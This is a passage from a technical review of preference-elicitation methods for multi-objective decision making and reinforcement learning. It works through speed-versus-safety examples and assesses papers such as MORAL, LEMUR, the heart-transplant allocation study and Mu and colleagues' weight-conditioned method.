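|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 74.2% | 61.4% | 43.8% |
| To estimate all the priorities well | 77.5% | 60.6% | 47.9% |
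| Patrick Harker's rule from 1987 | 77.7% | 61.9% | 49.6% |
| A revised version of Harker's rule | 82.4% | 70.7% | 53.4% |
| Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's rule | 82.1% | 68.2% | 56.0% |
| All 105 comparisons | 85.5% | 76.1% | 67.5% |

Many of the questions that give the best estimates overall concern options with no chance of winning, so they are clearly not the best questions for finding the winner. The new rule has no clear advantage over the revised version of Harker's rule. After 45 comparisons, it found the winner in 85.9%, 75.2% and 65.2% of runs, nearly as often as with all 105.

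The program can also stop early. It calculates an upper bound on the probability that the leader's priority is more than 5% below that of the best option, and stops once this bound is at most 10%. With 11 or 15 options, this saved 11% to 36% of the additional questions. In at most 9.5% of the runs stopped this way, the leader's priority was more than 5% below that of the best option. Across all runs, the average loss was between 0.4% and 3.6%. So when answers were noisy, the program often missed the best option but usually found one nearly as good.

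All of these users were simulated. Their errors were independent, and they never grew tired or refused to compare two options. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek say that the main next step is an experiment with people. Refusals would be a harder test because the rule concentrates on comparisons between the leader and its closest rivals, which are likely to include the pairs that an undecided user can't compare.

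### Allocating donor hearts

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) carried out the full process with real participants. Allocating donor hearts involves trade-offs among survival after the transplant, deaths on the waiting list, geography and fairness. Earlier studies often asked people which of two patients should get an organ. This study asked them to compare the overall results of different allocation systems, on the grounds that people should judge the results and let an algorithm work out how to achieve them.

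Participants answered about 40 questions on average, which gradually narrowed the set of possible weights towards a single vector. Zilberstein and colleagues combined the participants' weights and searched for the allocation policy with the highest weighted score. They compared policies with the best value achievable with hindsight. The current US policy achieved 66% of that value, while the new policy achieved 95% and was better on nearly every objective.

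That last result matters most for anyone who doubts the weights, because a policy that is better on every objective is better under all weights. Errors in the elicited weights could therefore affect the comparison only through the few objectives on which the new policy is worse. The 66% and 95% figures do depend on the weights, because the same elicited utility function defines the value that both policies are meant to achieve. Participants could also explain their choices in words. Zilberstein and colleagues gave these explanations to language models, but none predicted the answers better than a weighted sum.

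The questions described hypothetical results, deliberately including some that no current policy could produce. Medical practice and the supply of donors will change, and a utility function learned this way can still rank whatever policies become possible. But regret may not stay low when the available policies change. The user with speed weights between 3/7 and 5/8 could lose at most 0.375 points by choosing B, but if B became unavailable, the best remaining choice would be A, and the user could then lose a full point.

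## Estimating one user's weights by asking further questions

The heart-transplant study used successive questions to narrow each participant's possible weights. Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning do much the same, but they usually assign a probability to every possible weight vector instead of keeping a feasible set with a sharp boundary. Their programs are given each behaviour's score on every objective, or learn these scores first, and users then compare the behaviours overall. Nearly all of these methods assume that the user has a single fixed weight vector, so it matters how they handle a user whose speed weights range from 0.45 to 0.60.

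### Two questions and what they change

The procedure is a loop. The program starts with a belief about the weights, chooses a pair of behaviours and asks the user which is better. Bayes' rule then gives the new belief:

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(answer, given w).

Each weight vector gains or loses probability according to how well it predicted the answer. The program then asks another question, unless it already has a policy that is good enough.

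Suppose the program considers only five speed weights, all equally likely at the start, and the user's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with scores out of ten. The program asks the user to choose between A and B, then between B and C, and the user picks B both times.

| Speed weight | Belief at the start | Chance of picking B over A | Belief after one answer | Chance of picking B over C | Belief after both |
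|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 96% | 34% | 9% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 20% | 87% | 31% | 29% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 62% | 22% | 62% | 36% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 29% | 10% | 87% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 9% | 3% | 96% | 8% |

The first answer makes low weights on speed more likely, and the average weight falls from 0.50 to 0.34. At that average, C scores 6.6 and B scores 6.0, so the program now ranks C first, though the user hasn't been asked about that drive. The second answer brings the average back to 0.50 and puts B ahead.

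The program can decide when to stop by calculating its expected loss, which is how far its chosen drive falls short of the best one, averaged over the belief. The expected loss is 1.28 points at the start, 0.57 after one answer and 0.80 after two. It rises after the second answer because the program had given that answer only a 38% chance. A program that stopped as soon as the expected loss fell below 0.6 would have asked one question and chosen C, which this user likes less than B.

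*Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization* (Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard, 2020) uses a Bayesian approach to tolerate mistaken answers, and runs the loop on problems with far too many options to list. The method covers ordered weighted averages as well as weighted sums. An ordered weighted average attaches its weights to the worst score, the next worst and so on, whichever objectives those happen to be. It can represent the user who judges each drive by its worse score, which a weighted sum cannot do with any speed weight. But it always rates A and C as equal, since both have a 2 and a 9, so somebody has to choose the right form before the questions start.

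### Pairs, rankings and clusters

Watching two drives to give one answer is slow, and a user who has already watched several could say more about them. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) compares four kinds of question. With pairwise questions, the user compares the winner of the last comparison with a new option. With ranking, the user inserts each new option into a growing ranked list. With clustering, the user names the best option and sorts the others into groups of decreasing quality. In a mixed format, the user ranks only the top few.

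Ranking produced the better models, and participants in the user study liked it most. For the same number of options, the program records as many pairs from ranking as from pairwise questions, but ranking gives a complete ordering, while pairwise answers usually give only a partial one. The equal count slightly understates the effort of ranking, because a user has to compare a new option with several others to place it in the list.

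These programs fit a Gaussian process instead of estimating weights. It gives every score vector an estimated overall value and a margin of uncertainty, and it can fit a user who likes balanced drives. Zintgraf and colleagues started it from a weighted sum with equal weights. This helped a lot at first but limited the model once there were enough answers, so they recommend removing it after the early questions. They also added imaginary comparisons with an option that scores the best possible on everything and one that scores the worst. Such dominance pairs would add no information under linear scalarization, but here they train the model to treat higher scores as better.

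The study included a real application to traffic regulation with the city of Amsterdam. The program showed users only achievable options, partly because impossible ones might raise false hopes.

Ranking is the hardest format for the user with the range of weights, who has no place for A in the list. Clustering suits this user better. If the user names B as the best, groups A with C and puts D last, the program records that B beats A and C and that both of those beat D. It correctly records nothing about A against C. But the preference for B over A is spurious, and arises only because the user has to name a single best option. Zintgraf and colleagues assume that the user has a true value for each option and compares these values with some random error, so their model would treat the spurious preference as slightly noisy evidence about those values.

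### Learning the objectives before the weights

The loop needs scores, but often nobody has written a rule for computing them. *MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) starts with demonstrations by several experts who have different priorities. It uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from each expert's behaviour. The program then asks one person to compare pairs of its behaviours, and uses the answers to learn the weights for combining the reward functions. Meanwhile, it practises the task using the average of its current probability distribution over the weights.

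Separately learned rewards have arbitrary scales, so Peschl and colleagues divide each one by the total earned by a program imitating the same expert. The weights can correct for any remaining mismatch because they come from overall comparisons. The scale still affects how much one answer changes the belief about the weights, and with very large rewards a single answer could rule out most of their possible values.

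In one test, six people are lost in a small grid world that also contains a fire extinguisher. The designers' reward covers only time spent at the extinguisher, and the reward for rescuing people comes from 50 demonstrations. A scripted user prefers whichever behaviour saves more people and considers the fire only when there is a tie. After 25 answers, the program saved 5.76 people on average and scored 40.1 for fighting the fire. The method of Christiano and colleagues, which learns a single reward from comparisons alone, saved 5.62 people and scored 12.3 after 1,000 answers.

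However, Christiano and colleagues' method started without the demonstrations or the designers' reward, and Peschl and colleagues gave it the extra answers to make up for this. The test still suggests that finding the weights for two known rewards takes far fewer answers than learning a whole reward function. Ten answers were enough to produce a policy that reliably saved everyone, though it was somewhat worse at fire-fighting.

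Neither of the main scripted users has a weight vector. The user in the rescue test has lexicographic priorities, which no fixed weights reproduce in general. In this small world, though, a large weight on rescue leads to the right policy. In a second world, where a program can deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, the scripted user wants the three in a set ratio, such as 3 to 1 to 1. This user would prefer three deliveries, one person helped and one tile cleaned to four of each, even though the second option dominates the first. The learned policies still came close to most of the requested ratios. So a program can behave well with weights that don't describe the user, at least when the behaviours it can produce are limited.

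Peschl and colleagues found that choosing the questions mattered. The error fell as they asked more chosen questions, while 50 random questions did worse than 25. When one answer in ten was random, the error rose sharply, but chosen questions with 30% random answers still did slightly better than random questions with error-free answers. People's mistakes are probably not spread equally across easy and hard pairs, the way these random answers were.

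### Easy questions for the scores, hard ones for the weights

If people can compare behaviours on one objective but struggle to compare them overall, it makes sense to use each kind of comparison where it is most informative. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) uses a method built around this division, with human values such as safety or comfort as the objectives. For each pair of behaviours, an agent reports which is better on each value and which is better overall by the agent's own priorities.

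The answers about single values determine a reward vector, which the whole society shares. The overall answers determine the weights, but only for clusters of agents with similar priorities. The formal problem puts the two in order. The reward vector must agree as well as possible with the single-value answers, and given that reward vector, the clusters and weights minimize

(1 − representativeness) / (1 + conciseness).

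Representativeness is the average share of an agent's overall answers that its cluster's weights reproduce. Conciseness is the share of pairs on which the two most similar clusters disagree, so it is low when two clusters are nearly the same. The program repeatedly assigns each agent to the cluster that fits best and then adjusts the rewards and weights, while asking new questions about behaviours from the policies it is learning.

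The tests used two simulated societies. In one, 15 firefighters with five different weight vectors balance professionalism against saving lives at all costs. In the other, 28 agents with 14 different weight vectors want a car to reach its destination, respect pedestrians and avoid bumps. Each agent supplied 200 comparisons for every value and 200 overall comparisons, and half of them all were kept for testing. The baselines were an earlier version of the method without further questions and Mu, Luan and Jia's method, which learns policies for all weightings. The latter doesn't estimate anyone's weights, so Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues matched each agent afterwards to the best of a set of evenly spaced weight vectors.

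| Method | Overall answers reproduced, firefighters | Overall answers reproduced, car | Greatest loss, firefighters | Greatest loss, car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version, no further questions | 91.5% | 77.1% | 46.7 | 18.6 |
| Mu and colleagues | 92.2% | 89.0% | 1.24 | 1.78 |
| Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues | 96.8% | 90.8% | 0.17 | 1.52 |

The greatest loss is the largest shortfall, across all weights, of the clusters' policies relative to a reference set of policies. Further questions clearly help. The earlier version reproduced 91.5% of the firefighters' answers but still produced very poor policies, because its rewards fitted the comparisons but were wrong about behaviours that the comparisons did not cover. The advantage over Mu and colleagues' method is convincing for the firefighters, but for the car the difference in loss is well within the variation between the ten runs.

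The single-value answers seem to have helped. The new method's rewards ordered pairs correctly 97% of the time for professionalism and 75% for comfort, compared with 86% and 65% for Mu and colleagues' method. Its questions are also simpler, since no agent has to judge a pair under weights that somebody else supplies.

Yet the weights the method finds may not match any individual's. In the car test it found between four and six clusters for 14 different weight vectors, so it gave most agents shared weights that differed slightly from their own. The method also assumes that everyone nearly agrees about what each value means. Agents in the tests could report indifference but could not refuse to compare, and a program computed every answer from known rewards. The tests therefore show that the division of labour works when the overall answers are available, but people find those answers difficult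 to give.

### Searching for a near-tie

Shao and colleagues treat close calls differently. Their users, as described earlier, have fixed weights and answer "indistinguishable" when two overall values are within a small margin ε, and they deliberately ask questions to elicit that answer.

Suppose a user has a speed weight of 0.4 and a margin of half a point. The program begins with the best policies for each single objective, A for speed and C for safety. The user prefers C, which is worth 6.2 against 4.8. The next question offers A for certain or a gamble that gives C with probability p and otherwise a failed trip that scores zero on both objectives. At p = 0.5 the gamble is worth 3.1, and the user takes A. At p = 0.75 it is worth 4.65, and the user can't tell the difference. The program stops there and treats the two as equal:

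2 + 7w = 0.75 × (9 − 7w),

which gives w = 0.39.

Three questions were enough, but the user would have given the same final answer for any p between 0.69 and 0.85, so the estimate could have been anywhere from 0.36 to 0.44. At 0.44 the program would choose B instead of C, and the user would lose 0.2 points.

With k objectives, the program needs at most on the order of k log(k/ε) comparisons. This is very few. Doubling the objectives only slightly more than doubles the questions, and making the user ten times as discerning adds a fixed number per objective. The guarantee about the resulting policy is weaker. In the better of two versions, its shortfall is at most proportional to

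k^(13/6) · ε^(1/3),

so the user's margin must shrink to an eighth to halve the bound. Shao and colleagues don't know whether this is the best possible.

Near-identical policies could still ruin the weights, as in the earlier example. To avoid this, the program picks policies that differ as much as possible in directions it has not yet covered. If all the available policies are nearly the same in some direction, the better version leaves that direction out. The weights may then be badly wrong in that direction, but no policy can gain or lose much from the error.

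The gamble needs a policy worth zero on every objective. Shao and colleagues suggest doing nothing, such as not making the journey. That wouldn't work for these drives, because a parked car is perfectly safe and so would be worth more than zero on safety.

Users also have to be able to compare policies. A policy tells the car what to do in every possible situation, and nobody could judge its safety from such a list. The program therefore shows each policy as at most k + 1 behaviours with probabilities attached, whose average scores exactly equal those of the policy. For speed and safety, this means at most three drives. A random sample of drives, though simpler, would usually leave out a rare crash, so users who care only about safety would see no difference between the policies.

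The user with the range of weights would decline the first question, about A and C. If the program treated this as a near-tie, it would estimate a speed weight of 0.50. It would have this estimate after one question, and no later answer would show that the user had meant something else. Users may also hesitate over gambles because of the risk.

### Choosing questions that people can answer

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identifies a problem with volume removal, a popular rule that picks the question expected to eliminate the most weight vectors. Nobody may be able to answer that question. In the paper's example, a robot is learning how fast to reach for a plate, and every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is considered equally likely. To halve the possibilities, the robot should ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

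The same thing happens with the drives. At the start of the table above, the A–C question splits the belief in half, and so does a question about two similar drives that score (6, 5) and (5, 6). Volume removal rates the two questions as equally good, and would give the same rating to a question that shows one drive twice. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options is always among the best under this rule. They conclude that the rule works in practice only because the search usually gets stuck on some other question. MORAL also uses volume removal, but it draws its pairs from behaviours the program has just produced, and a scripted user can answer even when the two behaviours are very similar.

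Their alternative is to maximize information gain:

H(answer) − average of H(answer, given w),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals one bit for a fair coin toss. The first term is the program's uncertainty about what the user will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the program knew the weights, so it reflects how unsure the user is. A good question has an answer that the program can't predict but the user can give confidently.

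With the five speed weights from the table, the A–C question yields 1 − 0.34 = 0.66 bits. The question about the two similar drives yields only 1 − 0.95 = 0.05 bits, because even a user with a speed weight of 0.9 would choose the faster one just 69% of the time. The question about the dominance pair, B and D, yields about 0.01 bits, because the user's answer is already easy to predict.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the two rules in simulations and in a user study, which included a Fetch robot (a wheeled robot with one arm). Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and the robot learned faster from them. Computing information gain takes no longer than computing volume removal. Information gain also provides a natural stopping point, when no remaining question would yield enough information to justify the user's time or effort. If a question had to yield more than 0.1 bits to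 be worth asking, the program would ask about A and C but never about the two similar drives.

This is a real improvement, but it can't remove the underlying difficulty. For any conflict pair of drives, the overall lead of the faster one is

(difference in speed + difference in safety) × (w − threshold),

with both differences taken as positive. For A and C this is 14 × (w − 0.5). A question is easy if the lead is large, so either the drives must differ a lot or the threshold must be far from the user's weight. Early on, the program has little idea where that weight is, and many useful thresholds are far from it. Once the belief has narrowed to the right region, every threshold worth asking about is close to the weight, and only the differences between the drives can help. With scores out of ten they can't add up to more than 20. For a user with a speed weight of 0.52, a question with its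 threshold at 0.5 can never involve a lead of more than 0.4 points. It fits this picture that Bıyık and colleagues found their questions particularly easy at the start of learning.

A deeper problem arises if people refuse because the objectives conflict. Choosing questions by information gain favors A and C over the two similar drives because A and C are so different. But a person who is unwilling to trade speed against safety should find A and C the harder pair. In the model of Drago and colleagues, with the same settings as before, the chance of the answer "incomparable" is 99% for A and C and only 33% for the similar drives. The two models therefore differ on which question is easy. The experiment with the "I don't know" button gives some support to the model of Drago and colleagues.

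Bıyık and colleagues let users answer "About Equal", which helps those who can't see a difference. But if a user gives that answer for A and C because they are unwilling to decide, the program again records a refusal as a tie. For such a user, it would be better to ask about pairs with thresholds well away from 0.5 to find where the refusals begin and end. Those answers would reveal the range itself, but a rule designed to find a single weight gives the program no reason to ask for them.

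### Weights from what a person does

The way someone drives reveals something about how they weigh speed against safety, without their having to answer any questions. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2023), in *Inferring Preferences from Demonstrations in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, infer weights from such behaviour. They train one program to act under any weights it is given, run it with many different weights and record the total score on each objective. They then train a neural network to predict the weights from the totals. The trained network takes less than a second per demonstration, whereas two older methods have to train again for each one.

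One test is a standard game in which a submarine can fetch any of ten treasures, and the more valuable ones take longer to reach. Each treasure is the best choice for some interval of weights. The network's estimate fell in the right interval for all ten, even when the demonstrations included one or two wasted steps. The older methods were right for eight or nine.

The intervals differ greatly in width, though. The tenth treasure is best for any treasure weight from 0.51 to 1, and the network's estimate for it is 0.75. A network trained to minimize squared error returns the average of the weights that led to the same behaviour in training. The 0.75 therefore reflects the weights that Lu and colleagues sampled and is little evidence of where in the interval the demonstrator's weight lies. Similarly, when all four drives are available, choosing B narrows the speed weight to between 3/7 and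 4/7, while choosing A shows only that it is above 4/7.

Results with more objectives are harder to judge. One test used a game about collecting coloured items, with six weights and four scenarios. The method had much smaller average errors than the older methods. But in the cooperative scenario, the true weight on red items was 0.30 and the estimate from good demonstrations was 0.07. For three of the four scenarios, the estimates were almost identical although the true weights differed. Very different weights can lead to similar behaviour, and then no method could tell them apart from behaviour alone.

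All the demonstrators were trained programs, and their mistakes were of the same kind as those in the network's training data. Lu, Mannion and Mason (2024) add a proof of correctness and an analysis of computing time in a journal version. The method assumes a linear scalarization, behaviour close to optimal, and totals that depend on preferences alone. A nervous or unskilled driver would break the last two assumptions, since driving slowly for lack of skill looks just like driving slowly for safety.

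One remedy is to combine demonstrations with comparisons, as Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) do in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*. One of their simulated tests involves choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The values are correlated across routes, which is a familiar obstacle.

A user can't leave a choice blank in a demonstration, because anyone who drives has to drive in some particular way. The user with the range of weights might drive like B one day and like A the next. If the training weights were evenly spread, the network's estimate would be 0.50 on the first day and 0.79 on the second, and 0.79 is far outside the user's range.

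*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) treats learning several objectives from noisy answers as a form of inverse reinforcement learning. It aims for Pareto-optimal rewards, which leaves more room for a user without exact weights than a single estimate does. But a model that treats variation in the user's answers only as noise can't detect that the user has no exact weight. Suppose the user must choose between A and C twenty times, tosses a coin each time, and picks each drive ten times. Starting from an even spread, the Bayesian loop would put about 95% of the probability between 0.44 and 0.56, as it would if the user had a weight of 0.50 and made mistakes. If the program had asked about A and B instead, the same coin tosses would have centred the distribution near 0.57.

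## Learning policies for every weighting instead of estimating one

A user who decides between A and C by tossing a coin has no exact weight for a program to find. Mu and colleagues avoid this problem by training a policy that takes a weight vector as an input, so somebody can choose the weights after training. On an icy day, the driver could raise the weight on safety, and the car would drive differently without retraining.

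### Questions that come with weights

To learn such a policy, the program needs a reward for each objective, which it learns from comparisons. Each question shows two behaviours and also states a weight vector, such as 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety. The user says which behaviour is better under those weights. The label p is 1 if the user picks x, 0 if the user picks y, and 0.5 if the user picks neither. (Anyone reimplementing the method should check the coding, because the paper's definition and its scripted user number the two preferences in opposite ways.)

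A neural network scores every action on every objective. Write R(x) for the vector of total scores of behaviour x, where each step counts 1% less than the one before. The Bradley-Terry model, with the weighted total w·R(x) as the reward of x, then gives the probability P that the user prefers x to y. Training minimizes the average over all the answers of

−p log P − (1 − p) log(1 − P).

The network can learn separate scores from these single answers because the weights vary. Suppose a person who scores the drives as in the earlier table compares A and B. They pick B when the speed weight is 0.5 and A when it is 0.6, switching at 4/7, so A's lead in speed is three quarters the size of B's lead in safety. The switching points for the other two pairs, 3/7 for B and C and 1/2 for A and C, give two more ratios. Unlike separate comparisons on speed and on safety, the three ratios together fix the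 scores of A, B and C relative to one another, apart from the zero points and one common unit.

The program acts at random at first, later follows its current policy, and stores its experience throughout. At regular intervals it picks 300 pairs of segments and 10 weight vectors and requests a preference for every combination. It then refits the reward network, recalculates the rewards of all its stored experience and improves the policy with envelope Q-learning, an existing method that estimates the future score vector of each action under each weighting. When it updates the policy for one weighting, it can reuse a good course of action that it found under another.

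Each round of questions produces 3,000 labels. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took three to five seconds per label, and at that rate one person would need between two and a half and just over four hours to label a single round. Many of the labels are redundant. With two objectives, the answer about a pair can switch at most once as the speed weight rises, so only 20 of the 1,024 possible patterns of ten strict answers are consistent.

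### Four theorems and their assumptions

Mu and colleagues make four assumptions:

1. For any two segments and any weights there is a correct label, and these labels are transitive, don't change over time and don't depend on which segment comes first.
2. A teacher exists who can supply all of these labels.
3. The labels come from a true reward function with bounded values.
4. A policy that is optimal under one weight vector is also optimal under all sufficiently similar ones.

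The first two theorems concern an idealized procedure that goes through a grid of weight vectors and, at each one, keeps every policy that no other policy beats. By Theorem 1, all the policies it keeps are on the Pareto front if the segments are long enough. By Theorem 2, it finds the whole front if the front is convex. Theorem 3 covers fronts of any shape and needs only comparisons on one objective at a time. By Theorem 4, if the learned reward ranks all segments as the teacher would under every weighting, maximizing it produces the policy that is best for the teacher's stated weights.

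The fourth assumption is too strong as written. At a speed weight of 4/7, A and B are both optimal, but B is better just below that weight and A is better just above it. The assumption can hold only if a single policy is optimal under all weights, in which case there is no trade-off to learn. The argument needs only a grid fine enough to have a point in every region where a different policy is best. For the drives, the narrowest region is B's, which is 1/7 wide.

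"Long enough" can also be very long. If any two segments differ by at least δ in total weighted reward, and no single step earns more than r, a corollary gives the required number of steps as

log(δ(1 − γ) / 2r) / log γ,

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, as in the experiments, and δ and r both equal to 1, this comes to 528 steps. The experiments used segments of 3 to 10 steps. That is no problem in a task whose episodes last only six steps, because a segment can then cover the whole episode, but elsewhere the guarantee doesn't obviously apply.

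The proof of Theorem 4 moves from ranking segments to ranking policies by letting the segments grow. This leaves a gap when outcomes depend on chance, because an ordering of behaviours then isn't enough to find the best policy, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Answers under many weightings often fill the gap because they reveal relative sizes, as they did for A, B and C. They don't fill it if the behaviours never conflict.

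The procedures in the first three theorems also examine every policy. A five-by-five grid with four possible moves per cell has about 10¹⁵ deterministic policies. So these theorems describe what a perfect teacher's answers determine in principle, and the algorithm in the experiments searches differently.

### Policies that tie on one objective

The procedure behind Theorem 3 ranks one policy above another only if it is strictly better on every objective. Suppose the car can also produce a drive that scores (9, 1). A dominates this drive because it is just as fast and also safer. But A isn't strictly faster, so the procedure doesn't rank A above it. No other drive beats it on both objectives, so the procedure keeps it even though it is dominated.

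The proof does not cover this case because it rests on the claim that any policy off the front is worse than some other policy on all objectives at once. A second proof, in an appendix, uses the same strict test. The procedure actually finds the whole front plus any policies that are dominated only by policies they tie with on at least one objective. Such ties are likely when an objective is coarse, such as whether the car crashed.

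Theorem 1 has the same problem when a weight is zero. If speed has all the weight, A ties with the drive that scores (9, 1), and the procedure keeps both. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) gives the correct condition. The best policy is on the Pareto front if every weight is positive. If some weights are zero, the only guarantee is that no other policy beats it on every objective.

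One could repair Theorem 3 by dropping any policy that another one matches or beats on every objective and beats on at least one. That requires reliable information about ties, but the label 0.5 also covers cases where the user couldn't tell which policy was better. Suppose x is safer than y, and the user can't tell which is faster. If the program treats the 0.5 as a tie, it discards y, even though y might be faster and belong on the front. With this label, the strict rule keeps too many policies, but that seems better than discarding one the user would have wanted, as the repaired rule might.

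### Finding the front without finding the user

Apart from ties, Theorem 3 is encouraging because it relies on the comparisons that people find easiest. Their answers would keep even the balanced drive from the opening example, which scores (5, 5), although no weight vector puts it first when it replaces B.

But the answers describe only the drives. Two people with speed weights of 0.2 and 0.8 would give the same answers and then disagree about whether to pick A or C. Stating weights in the question doesn't change this, because both people would answer using the stated weights instead of their own.

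The algorithm that Mu and colleagues tested doesn't make use of Theorem 3's main advantage. It maximizes weighted sums, so it would never choose the balanced drive.

### Tests against a learner with the true reward

In the experiments, a scripted user computed every label from the task's true reward. Mu and colleagues compared their method with envelope Q-learning that received the true reward directly, and they ran each method five times per task.

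The learned policies were evaluated on two measures. Expected utility is the average weighted score over uniformly drawn weight vectors. Hypervolume is the size of the region of score vectors that the policies match or beat, measured from a poor reference point.

| Task | Objectives | Result against the learner with the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine and treasures | Treasure value, time | About equal on expected utility |
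| Fruit tree | Six nutrients | Equal on expected utility, better on hypervolume |
| Gathering gold and gems | Survival, gold, gems | Close on expected utility, worse on hypervolume |
| Energy storage | Electricity cost, battery wear | Better on expected utility, equal on hypervolume |
| Three-lane highway | Speed, keeping right, avoiding collisions | Better on both |

Matching a learner that knows the true reward is a good result, but beating it is odd, because the scripted user's answers came from that same reward and can't contain any extra information. Mu and colleagues suggest that preferences guide learning more flexibly. On the highway, the learner with the true reward improved, then got much worse and recovered slowly, perhaps because it first learned to drive fast and had to relearn after collisions. But the learned reward may just have been smoother or better scaled. Running the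 same Q-learning on a smoothed or rescaled version of the true reward would test this. Until someone does, the result is stronger evidence about optimization than about preferences.

The two measures can also give very different results. Suppose a program has learned to drive like A and C but not B. If w is uniform, leaving out B lowers expected utility by half a percent, from 7.29 to 7.25, because B is best only for a narrow range of weights and never by more than half a point. Hypervolume, measured from (0, 0), falls by a third, from 48 to 32. Mu and colleagues consider expected utility the more relevant measure, but it can change very little when a compromise like B is missing, even though B may be exactly what a user with moderate weights wants. Their gold-and-gems result, close on expected utility and worse on hypervolume, would be consistent with such a gap, although they attribute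 it to the reward model, which was imprecise because rewards in that task are rare.

### What the user still has to do

The method of Mu and colleagues still depends on the overall judgements that they say people find hard. It assumes a teacher who can rank any pair under any weights, and it requires the teacher to make ten such judgements per pair.

Stating the weights removes one reason for refusing, since the user no longer has to decide how much speed matters. Given the scores, the user whose own speed weights run from 0.45 to 0.60 could compare A with B at a stated weight of 0.55, where A comes to 5.85 and B to 6.0. But if the scores were available, the program could do this calculation itself. Without them, the user has to watch both drives, score their speed and safety in the units that the weights assume, and then do the arithmetic. Drago and colleagues criticize the method because,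 in their view, it gains a convenient statistical model by placing an extra burden on the user, who must be able to quantify each objective as well as combine them.

People who find these comparisons too hard will presumably often answer 0.5, which the loss treats as a tie. Suppose someone answers 0.5 for drives A and B at two different speed weights. The predicted difference between the drives is linear in the speed weight, so if it is zero at two weights, it is zero at all of them. If these are the only answers about the pair, the best fit makes A and B equally fast and equally safe. The experiments didn't test the effect of answering 0.5 out of uncertainty, because the scripted user gives that answer only when two weighted totals are exactly equal.

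Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumptions may fail in practice. They suggest other ranking methods for people whose answers aren't transitive, and they think that choosing questions actively could relax the assumption that the teacher can answer everything. Choosing questions better would shorten the work, but the teacher would still have to judge each one under stated weights.

The method doesn't estimate weights, so somebody has to choose them at the end. That may be easier than it sounds, because the user can try the car at several settings and keep one they like. The user with the range of weights would see B at a setting of 0.5 and A at 0.6, and could take either without ranking them. For this user, a choice of settings seems better than a single estimate. The method helps a designer much less if they have to fix one setting before anyone has tried the car.

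### Separate teachers

LEMUR, a system by Adikari and colleagues, learns a separate reward from each teacher and trains six policies that weight the teachers differently. All six learn from a shared store of experience.

In the main tests, scripted teachers each judged more than one objective. On a simulated running robot, for example, one put weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on saving energy, and the other reversed them. The program also varied the weights slightly from question to question and told the learner what they were, so the main version has much of the same burden as Mu and colleagues' questions. A simpler version, which a person could use without doing any arithmetic, asked each teacher only which segment they preferred. It still learned good compromises, though with somewhat lower returns and more variation between runs.

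The researchers compared LEMUR with five other methods on three simulated movement tasks and one in which a robot arm closes a drawer. Averaging the teachers' learned rewards, or pooling all their answers into one reward model, led to almost no progress. LEMUR came closest to the performance of a version that received the teachers' true rewards. It also did better than Peschl and colleagues' MORAL and a method that aims for fairness between the teachers.

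The comparison with Mu and colleagues' method is less one-sided. LEMUR's hypervolume was clearly larger only on the hopping robot task (3.67 million against 2.27 million). On the other three tasks, the two methods were within one standard deviation of each other, and Mu and colleagues' method had the higher average on two.

Adikari and colleagues attribute the pooled model's weaker returns to its having to average over conflicting answers. That is hard to accept if the model is given the weights behind each answer. If one teacher prefers A at a speed weight of 0.8 and another prefers C at 0.2, the same scores are consistent with both answers, so the model doesn't need to average them. The difference may come from another part of the implementation.

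The main learning curves also make compromise look easier than it is. They record, for each teacher, the best recent return from any of the six policies, so the two teachers' results may come from different policies. Methods with a single policy had to satisfy both teachers with that one policy. A separate measure avoids this problem by scoring a single run for both teachers and giving more weight to the worse-off teacher. On the running robot, LEMUR scored 4,886 on this measure, compared with 3,313 for Mu and colleagues' method. This is better evidence than the learning curves that LEMUR finds compromises.

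In the running robot task, LEMUR still worked fairly well when the researchers reversed up to 15% of the labels at random, while Mu and colleagues' method got worse. Each teacher normally answered 3,900 questions for LEMUR, but 260 were enough for adequate policies. Using longer segments helped more than choosing more cleverly which segments to show.

In a small human test, two of the researchers acted as teachers, one preferring fast running and the other calm movement with little effort. Each compared 200 pairs of short videos in under 30 minutes. Training on one teacher's answers alone produced long, bounding strides, and training on the other's produced a low crouch. LEMUR produced a gait that the researchers judged to be a balance between the two. They present this as a demonstration of feasibility, since the teachers knew both the task and the method. Each teacher also had a single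 clear instruction, so the test shows that people can answer the easy kind of question, but not whether either teacher could have traded speed against effort.

### Choosing which objective to ask about

Drago and colleagues describe *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025), by Raul Astudillo and colleagues, as also asking the user for a separate comparison on each objective. Bayesian optimization searches for good designs when each trial takes a lot of time or money, using a probabilistic model of how good the untried designs are. The user would give two answers per pair of drives if the objectives were speed and safety, and six if there were six objectives.

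Many of those answers may be unnecessary. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* treats each combination of a pair and an objective as a separate question that costs one label. The method trains a language model, and before asking anything it compares two numbers:

- q, the probability with which the language model currently favours the first response
- p, the estimated probability that the first response is better on the objective in question

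A question scores highly if q and p are far apart and the answer would change the model in a direction that earlier answers on that objective haven't covered. Suppose the model favours the first response with probability 0.8, while the estimates are 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.6, so the program prioritises asking about harmlessness and can skip helpfulness.

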